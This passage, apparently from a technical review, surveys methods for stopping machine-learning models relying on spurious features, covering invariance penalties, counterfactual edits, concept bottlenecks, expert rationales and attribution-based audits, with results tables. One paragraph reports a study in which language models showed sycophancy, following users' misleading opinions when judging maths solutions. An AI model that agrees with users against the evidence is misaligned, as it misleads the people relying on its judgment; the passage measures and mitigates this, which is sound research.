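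More recent work has not changed this picture much. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for text classification, cites a case study in which IRM helped little on realistic data, and notes that IRM's performance depends on the amount of data and on how common and strong the spurious link is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from benchmarks that the choice of model, the coverage of the data and the amount of tuning can matter as much as the algorithm. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, still defends invariance as a guide to what is true but describes the evidence for IRM over ordinary training as "limited". One reason the paper gives is that a label provides only a few bits of information about each example, which leaves too many possible representations.

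Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a setting. Splitting one dataset at random produces settings that don't differ, so every correlation looks stable. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher of science Federica Russo as saying there is no "golden recipe" for this choice.

The choice can even reverse which feature a method keeps. *Risk extrapolation*, a method related to IRM, penalises differences in error between settings. For a model that predicts b1 × X1 + b2 × X2, the mean squared error in the two-feature example is

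(1 − b1 − b2)² × variance of X1 + (1 − b2)² × noise in Y + b2² × noise in X2.

If only the noise in X2 differs between settings, the error stays the same only when b2 = 0, so the model has to rely on the cause. If only the noise in Y differs, b2 has to be 1, and the best such model relies entirely on the effect. If both differ, no model has the same error in every setting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives these solutions and several others. When only the noise in Y differs, IRM would still keep the cause, so two reasonable definitions of "invariant" can lead to opposite choices of feature on the same data.

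Domain experts could help by saying how hospitals or countries differ and which differences are likely to recur. The benchmarks do not test this, because their datasets already define the settings. Penalties across settings can also work when the shift is large, as they did in the intensive care study by Londschien and colleagues.

### Editing examples

People can also show a model which features should matter by editing examples. To create *counterfactually augmented data*, they rewrite a text just enough to change its label. For instance, they might turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive review of the same film. The word "horror" then appears once with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label.

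*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tried this with crowdworkers. In one task, a model had to decide whether the second sentence of a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The workers revised one sentence at a time so that the pair fit a different label.

| Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on revised pairs |
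|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 1,670 original and 6,600 revised pairs | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

For the same amount of data, the revisions raised scores on revised pairs by nearly 12 points and lowered scores on original pairs by about 4. On revised pairs, they were worth more than 60 times as much ordinary data. The revisions also weakened a known shortcut. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, which should not be enough to determine the answer, scored 69% after training on original data but 44% after training on the combined data.

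These revised test pairs came from the same editing process as the training data, so they may overstate how well the model would do elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues cite a later paper by Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) whose title states a negative result for the same task: *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. (SNLI is the collection of sentence pairs.)

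*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) suggests that these edits can be ineffective because workers often change only some of the features that matter. Suppose that remarks about the acting and remarks about the plot each agree with a film review's label 90% of the time. To reverse a review, a worker rewrites the remark about the acting and leaves the plot remark alone. In the rewritten reviews, the plot remark agrees with the new label only 10% of the time. It therefore agrees 50% of the time across the originals and rewrites combined, so a model learns to ignore it in the same way that it learns to ignore the word "horror".

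An editor who knows the subject could avoid this by changing everything relevant, or several editors could each change something different. A language model may also be able to make the edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model's rewrites led to better results than crowdworkers' rewrites on most sentiment tests from other sources. The crowdworkers' rewrites were more useful when people had also rewritten the test texts, perhaps because the training and test rewrites were so similar. Developers now also use machine-made edits to train reward models, which score the outputs of other models.

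An edit can instead change the spurious feature and leave the label alone. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use such edits without retraining the model. For each input, they create one version for every value of the named feature, then average the model's predictions:

prediction = Σₛ wₛ × model(version with value s).

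In one test by Matton and colleagues, a language model predicts from a biography whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. Suppose the description of the work implies a 70% chance of "attorney", but the model was trained on data in which 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men. For a man, the log-odds rise by log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9, and the model predicts 98%. For a woman, they fall by the same amount, and it predicts 11%. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of the biography gives 54%, whichever version was the original. This is below the correct 70%, but Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equal weights always rank cases correctly. They can sometimes also recover the correct probability by calculating better weights from the probability the model assigns to each version of the text.

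They fine-tuned six open-weight models on biographies with a 95% link to gender, then tested them on biographies with the link reversed. The average AUC was 0.27 for the original predictions and 0.93 for the averaged ones. They also tested *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, by having the models judge solutions to maths problems after reading a user's opinion of each solution. Without fine-tuning, the models had an AUC of only 0.11 on data where the opinions were mostly misleading, meaning they usually ranked correct solutions below incorrect ones. Averaging over different opinions raised this to 0.61. On the biographies, averaging improved the models without fine-tuning only from 0.76 to 0.79, as they had relied much less on gender.

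The researchers chose both features. They used simple rules to change the opinions and another language model, Claude Opus, to change the gender in the biographies. As with the training penalties, someone has to know about the spurious feature before using this method.

### Naming what the model may use

Experts may find it easier to list what a model should use than to foresee everything it should not. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a network predicts human-readable concepts from the image, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur, and a simpler model then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. If patients with severe arthritis often have their X-rays taken on a mobile scanner, the image may contain traces of the scanner. Nobody has to suspect this in advance, because the scanner is not on the list of concepts. Researchers have also built concept bottlenecks into game-playing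 agents.

The disadvantage is that experts' lists are incomplete. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease partly from a narrowed windpipe. A narrowed windpipe is a real sign of the disease, but most clinicians asked for relevant features would mention overinflated lungs and not the windpipe.

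*Concept credible models* use the known concepts, C, and also learn unknown ones, U, from the image. The difficulty is learning U without also learning a shortcut, S. Suppose the target is Y = C + U, and C and S are identical in the training data. Then 0.5 × C + 0.5 × S + U fits the training data as well as the true formula, but it fails when S no longer equals C.

One version of the method first fits a model using the known concepts, then fits a second model to the remaining error. If U is unrelated to C and S, the first model learns C, leaving only U for the second model to explain, so S gets no weight. If U is correlated with S, the second model can use the shortcut S. Suppose all three features have variance 1 and U has a correlation of 0.5 with S, and so with C. The first model then predicts 1.5 × C, because C also predicts part of U. The remaining error is U − 0.5 × C, which in training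 is the same as U − 0.5 × S. The second model can therefore give S a weight of −0.5 without making any training errors.

The other version fits everything at once but penalises weights on the unknown part more heavily:

penalty = |θx| + √(θx² + θc²),

where θc is the weight on a known concept and θx the weight on something learned from the image. Putting a weight of 1 on C costs 1, putting it on S costs 2, and splitting it equally costs about 1.21. When C and S are interchangeable, training therefore chooses C, even if U is correlated with both.

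But a model can still rely on a shortcut if the shortcut predicts something about the target that the known concepts do not. For example, use of the mobile scanner may indicate that a patient has trouble walking, which the listed findings might miss. Relying on the scanner then improves accuracy in training, just as relying on a genuine unknown concept would, and the penalty does not distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues set the penalty as high as they can without significantly reducing accuracy on held-out training data, so the model is likely to keep using a sufficiently useful shortcut.

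They tested the methods on photographs of 200 bird species, using labelled attributes such as beak colour as the known concepts. They added visual noise to the photographs and used the amount of noise as the shortcut, setting it so that it was redundant once the model knew the concepts.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 55.8% |
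| Concept bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no special penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Concept credible, fitted in two stages | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Concept credible, with the penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Allowing unknown concepts added a few points to the bottleneck's accuracy without making the model depend on the noise. The advantage disappeared when the network that predicts the concepts was also trained on data with the strongest version of the shortcut. A network that infers beak colour partly from visual noise passes information about the noise to the rest of the model through a permitted concept.

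The method did less well in a test on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid in the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers had no list of concepts from clinicians and instead used 2,048 internal features of a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, a related condition. Even with these features, sex still helped to predict the diagnosis in training. All the models got much worse as the link between sex and the diagnosis weakened and then reversed, although the concept credible model with the penalty remained the best. Wang and colleagues recommend that domain experts examine what the unknown part has learned, because the training procedure cannot distinguish a new sign of disease from a shortcut.

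## Training on experts' marked evidence and written reasons

An expert can't name a spurious feature she doesn't suspect, and she may miss some concepts when listing the permitted ones. She may find it easier to go through training examples and record why each one has its label. This record, called a *rationale*, can consist of marked words, a marked image region or written reasons. Training then pushes the model to rely on the same evidence.

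Rationales, like a list of permitted concepts, could help even when nobody has thought of the spurious feature. But few experiments have used practising experts, and most of the rationales below came from crowdworkers, existing datasets or the researchers themselves.

### Collecting rationales

Annotators usually mark the words or regions that support the label, and everything else counts as irrelevant. They can instead mark only what is irrelevant, such as a hospital's watermark. Recording an expert's gaze while she reads a scan would take no extra time, but people also look at things that don't matter. One dataset used in *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) approximates gaze recording. People saw a blurred photograph and used the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to answer a question about it.

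In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) measured how much effort it takes to mark evidence. They asked 178 crowdworkers to judge whether short texts were positive or negative, to mark the words that supported a given label, or to do both.

| Task | Average time per text | Agreement on labels (kappa) | Overlap between marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 141 seconds | 0.74 | – |
| Marks only, with the label given | 110 seconds | – | 0.78 |
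| Label and marks | 263 seconds | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. When the workers already knew the label, marking was quicker than labelling and their marks overlapped more. The same may hold in medicine when a biopsy has settled the diagnosis, although the time workers spent on movie reviews is a poor guide to how long a radiologist would take.

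An expert's mark shows where the evidence is but not why it matters. If an expert marks a patient's asthma as evidence, the mark does not show whether asthma raises or lowers the risk, and neither does an arrow extracted from a neural network.

Experts also cannot mark the absence of something. For example, an X-ray gets the label "no pneumonia" because nothing in the lungs looks wrong, and no single region shows that.

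A marked region can also contain both a permitted feature and a spurious one. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a tube into the chest to drain the trapped air. A model may learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. The tube goes into the space where the air is, so a box around the air will often include the tube. A radiologist would have to mark the tube separately as irrelevant.

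Written reasons can express all of this, but it is harder to make a model use them.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a training loss that many later methods build on. It needs an *attribution*, which is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. They use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. The loss has three terms:

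loss = Σₙ −log(probability of the correct label for example n)
+ λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × gradient of Σₖ log pₙₖ with respect to xₙ_d)²
+ λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is the ordinary classification error, or "right answers".
- The second is the "right reasons" term. Aₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The probability that the model gives to class k is pₙₖ. Only the gradients of irrelevant features add to the loss.
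- The third term keeps the model's weights θ small, as in much ordinary training.

The loss doesn't require large gradients for relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Far from the boundary between two classes, even a relevant feature may have a small gradient.

A classifier with two features shows how the terms interact. Let x1 be an object's shape and x2 its colour, each either +1 or −1, and suppose the log-odds of the first class are w1 × x1 + w2 × x2. If p is the probability of the first class, the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to colour is (1 − 2p) × w2. Marking colour as irrelevant therefore adds

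λ₁ × (1 − 2p)² × w2²

for each example. This is zero when the model is undecided and largest when it is confident.

If shape and colour both match the label in every training example, the classification error depends only on w1 + w2. The table compares three models whose weights add up to 3.

| Weights on shape and colour | Classification error | "Right reasons" term, before λ₁ | Sum of squared weights | Probability of the correct label if colour reverses |
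|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 9 | 95% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.049 | 1.84 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0 and 3 | 0.049 | 7.37 | 9 | 5% |

These models fit the training labels equally well, and the third term of the loss favours splitting the weight evenly. Only the "right reasons" term favours shape.

In this linear example, a large λ₁ has the same effect as deleting the colour column. The loss is more useful when the irrelevant part changes position between examples. Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a random corner of images of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in testing. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained without the squares.

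Held-out training data are a poor basis for choosing λ₁, as they are for other penalties. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their test, a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one left the model guessing at random.

People can mark just some of the examples. In a test with small coloured images that fitted two rules equally well, marks on about 5% of the examples made the network switch rules. Fifty marked examples, or 0.2%, were enough when every training batch included some of them.

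The same loss can also work without experts' marks. Ross and colleagues trained a model, treated the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant when training the next, and repeated the process. A domain expert could then choose from several accurate models that rely on different features. On the digits, the second model ignored the grey squares well enough to match ordinary accuracy, although some later models used them again.

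### Guiding image models with boxes

A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. A slight change in the grey square's shade could have no effect on a network's answer even though a large one would change it. Later methods therefore also use other attributions, such as the gradient multiplied by the input or the effect of hiding a feature completely.

These methods also differ in how they constrain the attributions. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four losses using boxes around objects in everyday photographs.

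| Loss | Attributions inside the box | Attributions outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | High and even | Low |
| Cross-entropy | High and even | No constraint |
| Adapted from Ross and colleagues | No constraint | Low |
| Energy | A large share of the total, anywhere in the box | A small share of the total |

A box around a horse also contains some grass, so a loss that rewards spreading attributions evenly over the box encourages the model to use the grass. The energy loss avoids this. It put the largest share of attributions inside the boxes, and making the boxes up to 50% larger hardly changed its results. Training with boxes on only 25 photographs, 1% of one training set, raised that share by up to 23 percentage points.

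On ordinary test photographs, better-placed attributions usually came at some cost in accuracy, since clues such as people next to bicycles still worked there.

The boxes did help when the background became misleading. In one version of the water bird task, every training photograph shows a water bird on water or a land bird on land, so reweighting cannot help. Rao and colleagues used boxes on a random 1% of the photographs. Accuracy on water birds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. This is a clear improvement for so few boxes, but the better model still misclassified 44% of these birds.

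They also reversed the task, so that the model had to classify the background and ignore the bird. Marking the area outside the boxes as relevant raised accuracy on the hardest group from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same boxes could serve both tasks, but someone had to specify whether the relevant area was inside or outside them.

### Training on altered images

Another approach is to change the input and specify how the model should respond. Ying, Hase and Bansal did this for models that answer questions about images. If the question is about the colour of a cat's eyes and someone has marked the eyes, training can include three kinds of altered image:

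- With everything except the eyes hidden, the model should still give the correct answer.
- With the eyes hidden, it should spread its probability evenly over all possible answers.
- With some of the unmarked parts put back, its answer should not change.

Their full method, VISFIS, combines the first two with two penalties on attribution scores. One lowers the scores of unmarked parts, and the other makes the scores match the marks. The table gives results on computer-generated scenes, with marks from the program that made them. The test questions had a different mix of opening words from the training questions.

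| Training | Accuracy on the shifted test |
|---|---|
| No marks | 36.8% |
| Random parts hidden | 39.1% |
| Unmarked parts hidden | 40.9% |
| Even probabilities when marked parts are hidden | 38.3% |
| Penalty on attributions to unmarked parts | 38.9% |
| Attributions made to match the marks | 41.6% |
| VISFIS | 43.8% |
| VISFIS with random marks | 33.3% |

Hiding random parts of the image produced more than half of the gain from hiding the unmarked parts, so some of the benefit did not come from the marks. But the full method did worse with random marks than with none, and the same was true on two sets of real photographs. On the set where people had sharpened blurred images, accuracy was 28.8% without marks, 31.2% with their marks and 27.5% with random marks. Ying and colleagues tested random marks because an earlier study had found that they improved such models as much as human marks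 did.

Their results also show why attributions that match the marks can be misleading. An attribution is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used. When attributions were among the most faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if they matched the marks closely and about 12.5% if they matched least. When attributions were among the least faithful, how closely they matched the marks was almost unrelated to whether the model was right.

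In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) trained models using masks like those a medical expert might draw around the relevant part of an image. The masks could improve accuracy under distribution shift, but the models whose attributions moved closest to the marked region did not reliably generalise best. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of an image. Traces left by a scanner, for example, can run through the whole image.

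### Marked words and random words

Guidance seems at first to work well for text. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on short film reviews with marked words and tested it on other kinds of review. Accuracy on short film reviews hardly changed. With the best of their loss functions, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.0% on Amazon reviews, from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the score on a new dataset rose from 46 to 55.

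Joshi and colleagues also found that a general list of positive and negative words worked slightly better on new datasets than marks on individual reviews. The list did worse on tests where small edits changed a review's meaning. A likely reason is that the list treats "great" the same way even when "not" comes before it.

Marking also seemed to save a lot of time. When the researchers started with 1,000 labelled reviews, half an hour of marking improved results on new datasets as much as 24 hours of labelling more reviews. They estimated that this meant marking about 50 reviews instead of labelling about 1,850 new ones. The benefit of marking levelled off after the first few hours.

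The usual explanation is that the model learns to rely on the marked words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked this by guiding one kind of attribution and then measuring others. The first three columns of numbers below give the chance that a marked word has a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Top-layer attention covers only the network's last layer, while rollout and DecompX trace the influence of words through all the layers.

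| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX | F1 score on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 35.6% | 27.9% | 57.5% | 94.4 |
| Guided by top-layer attention | 78.6% | 27.9% | 57.8% | 95.1 |
| Forced to match the marks on rollout | 63.2% | 89.1% | 81.3% | 92.4 |

Guiding the top layer changed the attributions there and almost nowhere else. The model can reduce the penalty by changing the last layer and still use unmarked words in the layers below. Even so, the guided model did slightly better on new reviews, mainly because fewer training runs produced a bad model.

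Training that forced the rollout scores to match the marks made the model rely more on the marked words, but its performance fell on all four new sets of reviews. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying more on the marked words does not seem to cause the improvement. It may even do harm if the marks are incomplete, because the model then learns to ignore useful words that nobody marked.

If reliance on the marked words isn't the cause, it may not matter which words people mark. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, which they trained to judge sentiment, hate speech and political stance. For each text, they replaced the human marks with the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the human-marked words where possible.

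Guiding models with random words often improved results about as much as using the words humans had marked, both on familiar data and on new datasets. The gains were largest with only 100 or 200 training examples, when a model can easily memorise the data. The researchers suspected that guidance of any kind adds noise that makes memorising harder. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that models could learn them only by memorising. The unguided models soon began to overfit, but the guided ones did not, whether their words were random or marked by humans.

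Random marks might have produced part of the gain that Joshi and colleagues got from half an hour of marking. If a study's only comparison is between training with expert marks and training without marks, it cannot show that the experts' knowledge helped.

The human marks did matter when there was a strong spurious feature. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and, in some of them, ended the sentences of positive reviews with exclamation marks and those of negative reviews with question marks. The table gives BERT's F1 scores with one of the five losses they tried. In the last column, the punctuation was swapped in the test reviews.

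| Share of training reviews changed | Marks | Ordinary reviews | Reversed punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 25% | Random | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 25% | Human | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 50% | None | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Random | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Human | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Random | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Human | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The random words never included the exclamation or question marks, so the advantage of the human marks came from pointing to words that carry the sentiment, not only from pointing away from the punctuation. At 75%, the human marks kept BERT usable on ordinary reviews, but it still failed almost completely when the punctuation was reversed.

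DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation. With a different loss and 25% of the reviews changed, its score on reversed punctuation was 0.51 without marks, 0.52 with marks on random words and 0.73 with human marks. With another loss, however, random marks led to a slightly higher score than human ones (0.74 against 0.71).

### Fine-tuning on written reasons

Experts can explain in writing how a piece of evidence supports the label, which they can't do by marking it. Researchers usually use these explanations by fine-tuning a language model to write an explanation as well as a label. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3 and explanations from existing datasets.

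For each test, they selected 1,000 training examples in which a spurious feature always agreed with the label. For example, every offensive post might be long and every inoffensive one short. Other features included the tense of the first verb and whether the first noun was plural. Nobody told the model about the feature, and the explanations did not mention it. The table gives accuracy on test data without the artificial link. The last two columns give averages over several features.

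| Task | No planted feature, labels only | No planted feature, with explanations | Planted feature, labels only | Planted feature, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking factual claims | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Which of two sentences makes sense | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Detecting offensive posts | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

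Explanations helped most where the planted feature had hurt performance most. Without such a feature, they usually lowered performance by a few points. On the sentence-pair task, Ludan and colleagues varied how strongly one spurious feature correlated with the label and found that explanations began to help only when the correlation exceeded about 0.8.

In a test much like the random-word comparison, they also gave each example an explanation written for a different example with the same label. On two tasks, this raised average accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the correct explanations. So about three-quarters of the gain depended on the explanation fitting its example. The swapped explanations may have helped because they still suited the label.

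Explanations written by GPT-3 also helped, though less than human ones. GPT-3 had ten human examples and the correct labels to work from, and its explanations gave gains of 8.3 points for factual claims and 10.1 for sentence pairs, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. But these tasks need only general knowledge, which GPT-3 already had, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model could write explanations in place of a specialist who knows something it does not.

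Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022; a different Ross) found less benefit in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They used spurious features already in the data. For example, in one set of sentence pairs, the word "sleeping" often appears when the second sentence contradicts the first. They tested the models on the pairs where such clues point to the wrong label.

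With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised accuracy on these pairs by 2.0 points for one of the larger models, BART-large, and by 3.6 for GPT2-medium. With more data, explanations often lowered accuracy. They reduced it by 4.5 points for the smaller BART-base trained on 10,000 examples. Results on a second task, answering common-sense questions, were more mixed.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

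- **Order.** GPT-3 wrote the explanation before the label, so the explanation could influence its answer. Ross and colleagues put the label first because earlier work had found this more accurate. An explanation that comes afterwards can affect the label only indirectly, through what the model learned in training.
- **Strength of the spurious feature.** Ludan and colleagues planted one feature that always agreed with the label. The clues in the other study were weaker and more numerous, and explanations helped GPT-3 only when the link was strong.
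- **Amount of data.** Ludan and colleagues always used 1,000 examples. At that size, explanations often helped in the other study too.
- **Size of the model.** GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while the largest model in the other study has 774 million. Larger models generally gained more in both studies. The smallest GPT-3 model lost 13 points on average when it had to write explanations and there was no planted feature.

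The content of the explanations mattered in both studies. When Ross and colleagues shuffled them, BART-large lost 2.5 points on the difficult pairs instead of gaining 2.0. On the common-sense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised its overall accuracy by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1. The difference remained when the explanations were cut to the same length. Experts who write reasons for training may therefore do better to focus on why the correct label is right.

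Even accurate explanations may not stop a model relying on the wrong feature. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) gave a model explanations of similar training examples as input, instead of training it to write its own. Explanations that identified the causal feature did not help the model use that feature rather than one that was only correlated with the label.

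Since these studies, many language models have begun to write out their reasoning before answering, without special training on experts' explanations, so they may already get some of the benefit that GPT-3 got. But they can still follow a spurious feature. The open-weight models that Matton and colleagues tested, for example, followed users' misleading opinions. An expert's explanation is likely to help most where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, such as why one hospital's asthmatic patients survive. The tasks in these studies didn't require that kind of knowledge.

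## Testing whether the model still uses the feature

Invariance penalties and experts' rationales often reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature without eliminating it, so someone has to test the finished model. The usual test is accuracy on held-out data, but these data often contain the same spurious links as the training data (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*).

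A model that relies on the wrong feature can even score higher on ordinary test data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using photographs with a watermark on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. On test photographs with the same watermark rates, these networks had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for networks trained with the watermark on half of each animal's photographs. When the watermark no longer indicated the animal, the first networks' AUC fell to 0.79, while the second networks' AUC stayed at 0.89.

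### Four kinds of test

The table lists the main alternatives, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | The model and some inputs | The feature has a high score, although the model may not rely on it |
| Groups where the feature contradicts the label | A record of which examples have the feature | The model makes more of the mistakes that the feature would cause |
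| Data with the link reversed | New or re-sampled examples | Accuracy depends on the feature or on something that goes with it |
| Edits that change only the feature | A way to edit inputs | Changing the feature changes the output |

Suppose a bird classifier correctly identifies 95% of birds on their usual background and 60% of birds on other backgrounds. If 90% of the test photographs show birds on their usual background, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If only 10% do, its accuracy is 63.5%.

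Re-sampling the same photographs to reverse the link therefore adds no information beyond the two group accuracies. New photographs are more useful, because exceptions are usually scarce. With only 20 exceptions, an accuracy estimate of 60% has a standard error of 11 points, compared with about 2 points with 500. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made choosing between models or tuning them unreliable.

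Groups can also differ in other ways. For example, birds away from their usual background might be smaller in the picture. Editing avoids this by comparing each example with an altered copy of itself. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used edits in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) to measure how far a model relies on a signal such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They added the tag to untagged images that the model had not assigned to the tag's class, then counted how many switched to that class. They classed a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal they tried.

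*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses edits to screen models that combine images with text. It looks for inputs where the image or the text influences the prediction unusually strongly. The method flagged every case with a planted image cue and 73.8% of those with a planted text cue, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text cues but gave false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets. These rates are rough because each group contained at most 15 inputs.

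### Attribution maps as detectors

Attribution maps are popular for audits because they need no new data. They can work well when the tester already knows what to look for. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained on images in which a white square in the corner marked the automobiles. The model scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% without it. Grad-CAM, a common type of map, peaked on the square in every marked image.

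Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, where the tester doesn't know what the spurious feature is. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they often did so even for models that didn't rely on it. When the tester had only images without the tag, the maps did little to reveal that a model relied on it. They were also poor at detecting reliance on the blur, even when the tester knew about it.

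The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Models that relied on a spurious signal received a median rating of 4 when people saw only predictions and 3 when they saw attribution maps. Telling people about possible spurious signals did not change either median. Participants rejected these models, with a median rating of 2, only when they were told about the signals and also saw scores for how strongly the model used named concepts, which someone has to choose in advance.

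The maps may still contain information that people miss. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell from a map whether the underlying model relied on a planted artefact. Its accuracy was 80% for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, against 50% for guessing. But it was trained on maps from 70 models that relied on the same artefact and 70 that did not, and an auditor looking for an unknown feature would not have such maps.

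A more basic problem is that attribution maps can highlight a feature the model never learned to link to an answer. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to their cat and dog networks and measured how much importance each map gave to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained more than 45% of the variation, while whether the watermark had gone with one animal in training explained at most 3%. Even networks that had never seen a watermark in training produced maps that highlighted it, much as an edge detector would. An auditor should therefore compare the map with one from a model that could not have learned the link. Maps can also look right when a model relies on the wrong thing, as they did for an agent trained to play Pong.

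The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which practising clinicians did not do much better with heatmaps. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and were right about 73% of the time without AI. Deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps pointing to irrelevant signs, such as low bone density, did not help them recover the lost accuracy. The clinicians might have noticed more, though, if someone had asked them to audit the model rather than diagnose patients.

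Some methods group the maps from a whole dataset to find unusual patterns. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person still has to decide whether each group reflects a valid strategy or a spurious one. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy, the best-known of these methods, had trouble with complex features and very rare exceptions.

### Finding cues and testing them with edits

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine several of these tests in an automatic method for text classifiers. Language models do the work that experts or annotators might otherwise do. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the method works as follows:

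1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as a negation word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Clean the list.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites it where necessary. After the removal of faulty and duplicate patterns, 172 remained.
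3. **Check the link with the labels.** The code runs on 5,000 examples. A cue must predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring cues.
4. **Screen the model.** The method takes examples where the cue is present but the correct label is not the one the cue suggests. It then tests whether the model gives the cue's label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
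5. **Edit the text.** GPT-4o removes the cue with as small a change as possible while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. The cue counts as confirmed if the probability of its label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

The screening step is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that 200 sentence pairs contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and the model calls 30% of them contradictions. It makes the same mistake on 15% of 200 other pairs that have no negation word and are not contradictions either. The overall rate is 22.5%, so

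z = (0.30 − 0.15) / √(0.225 × 0.775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.6.

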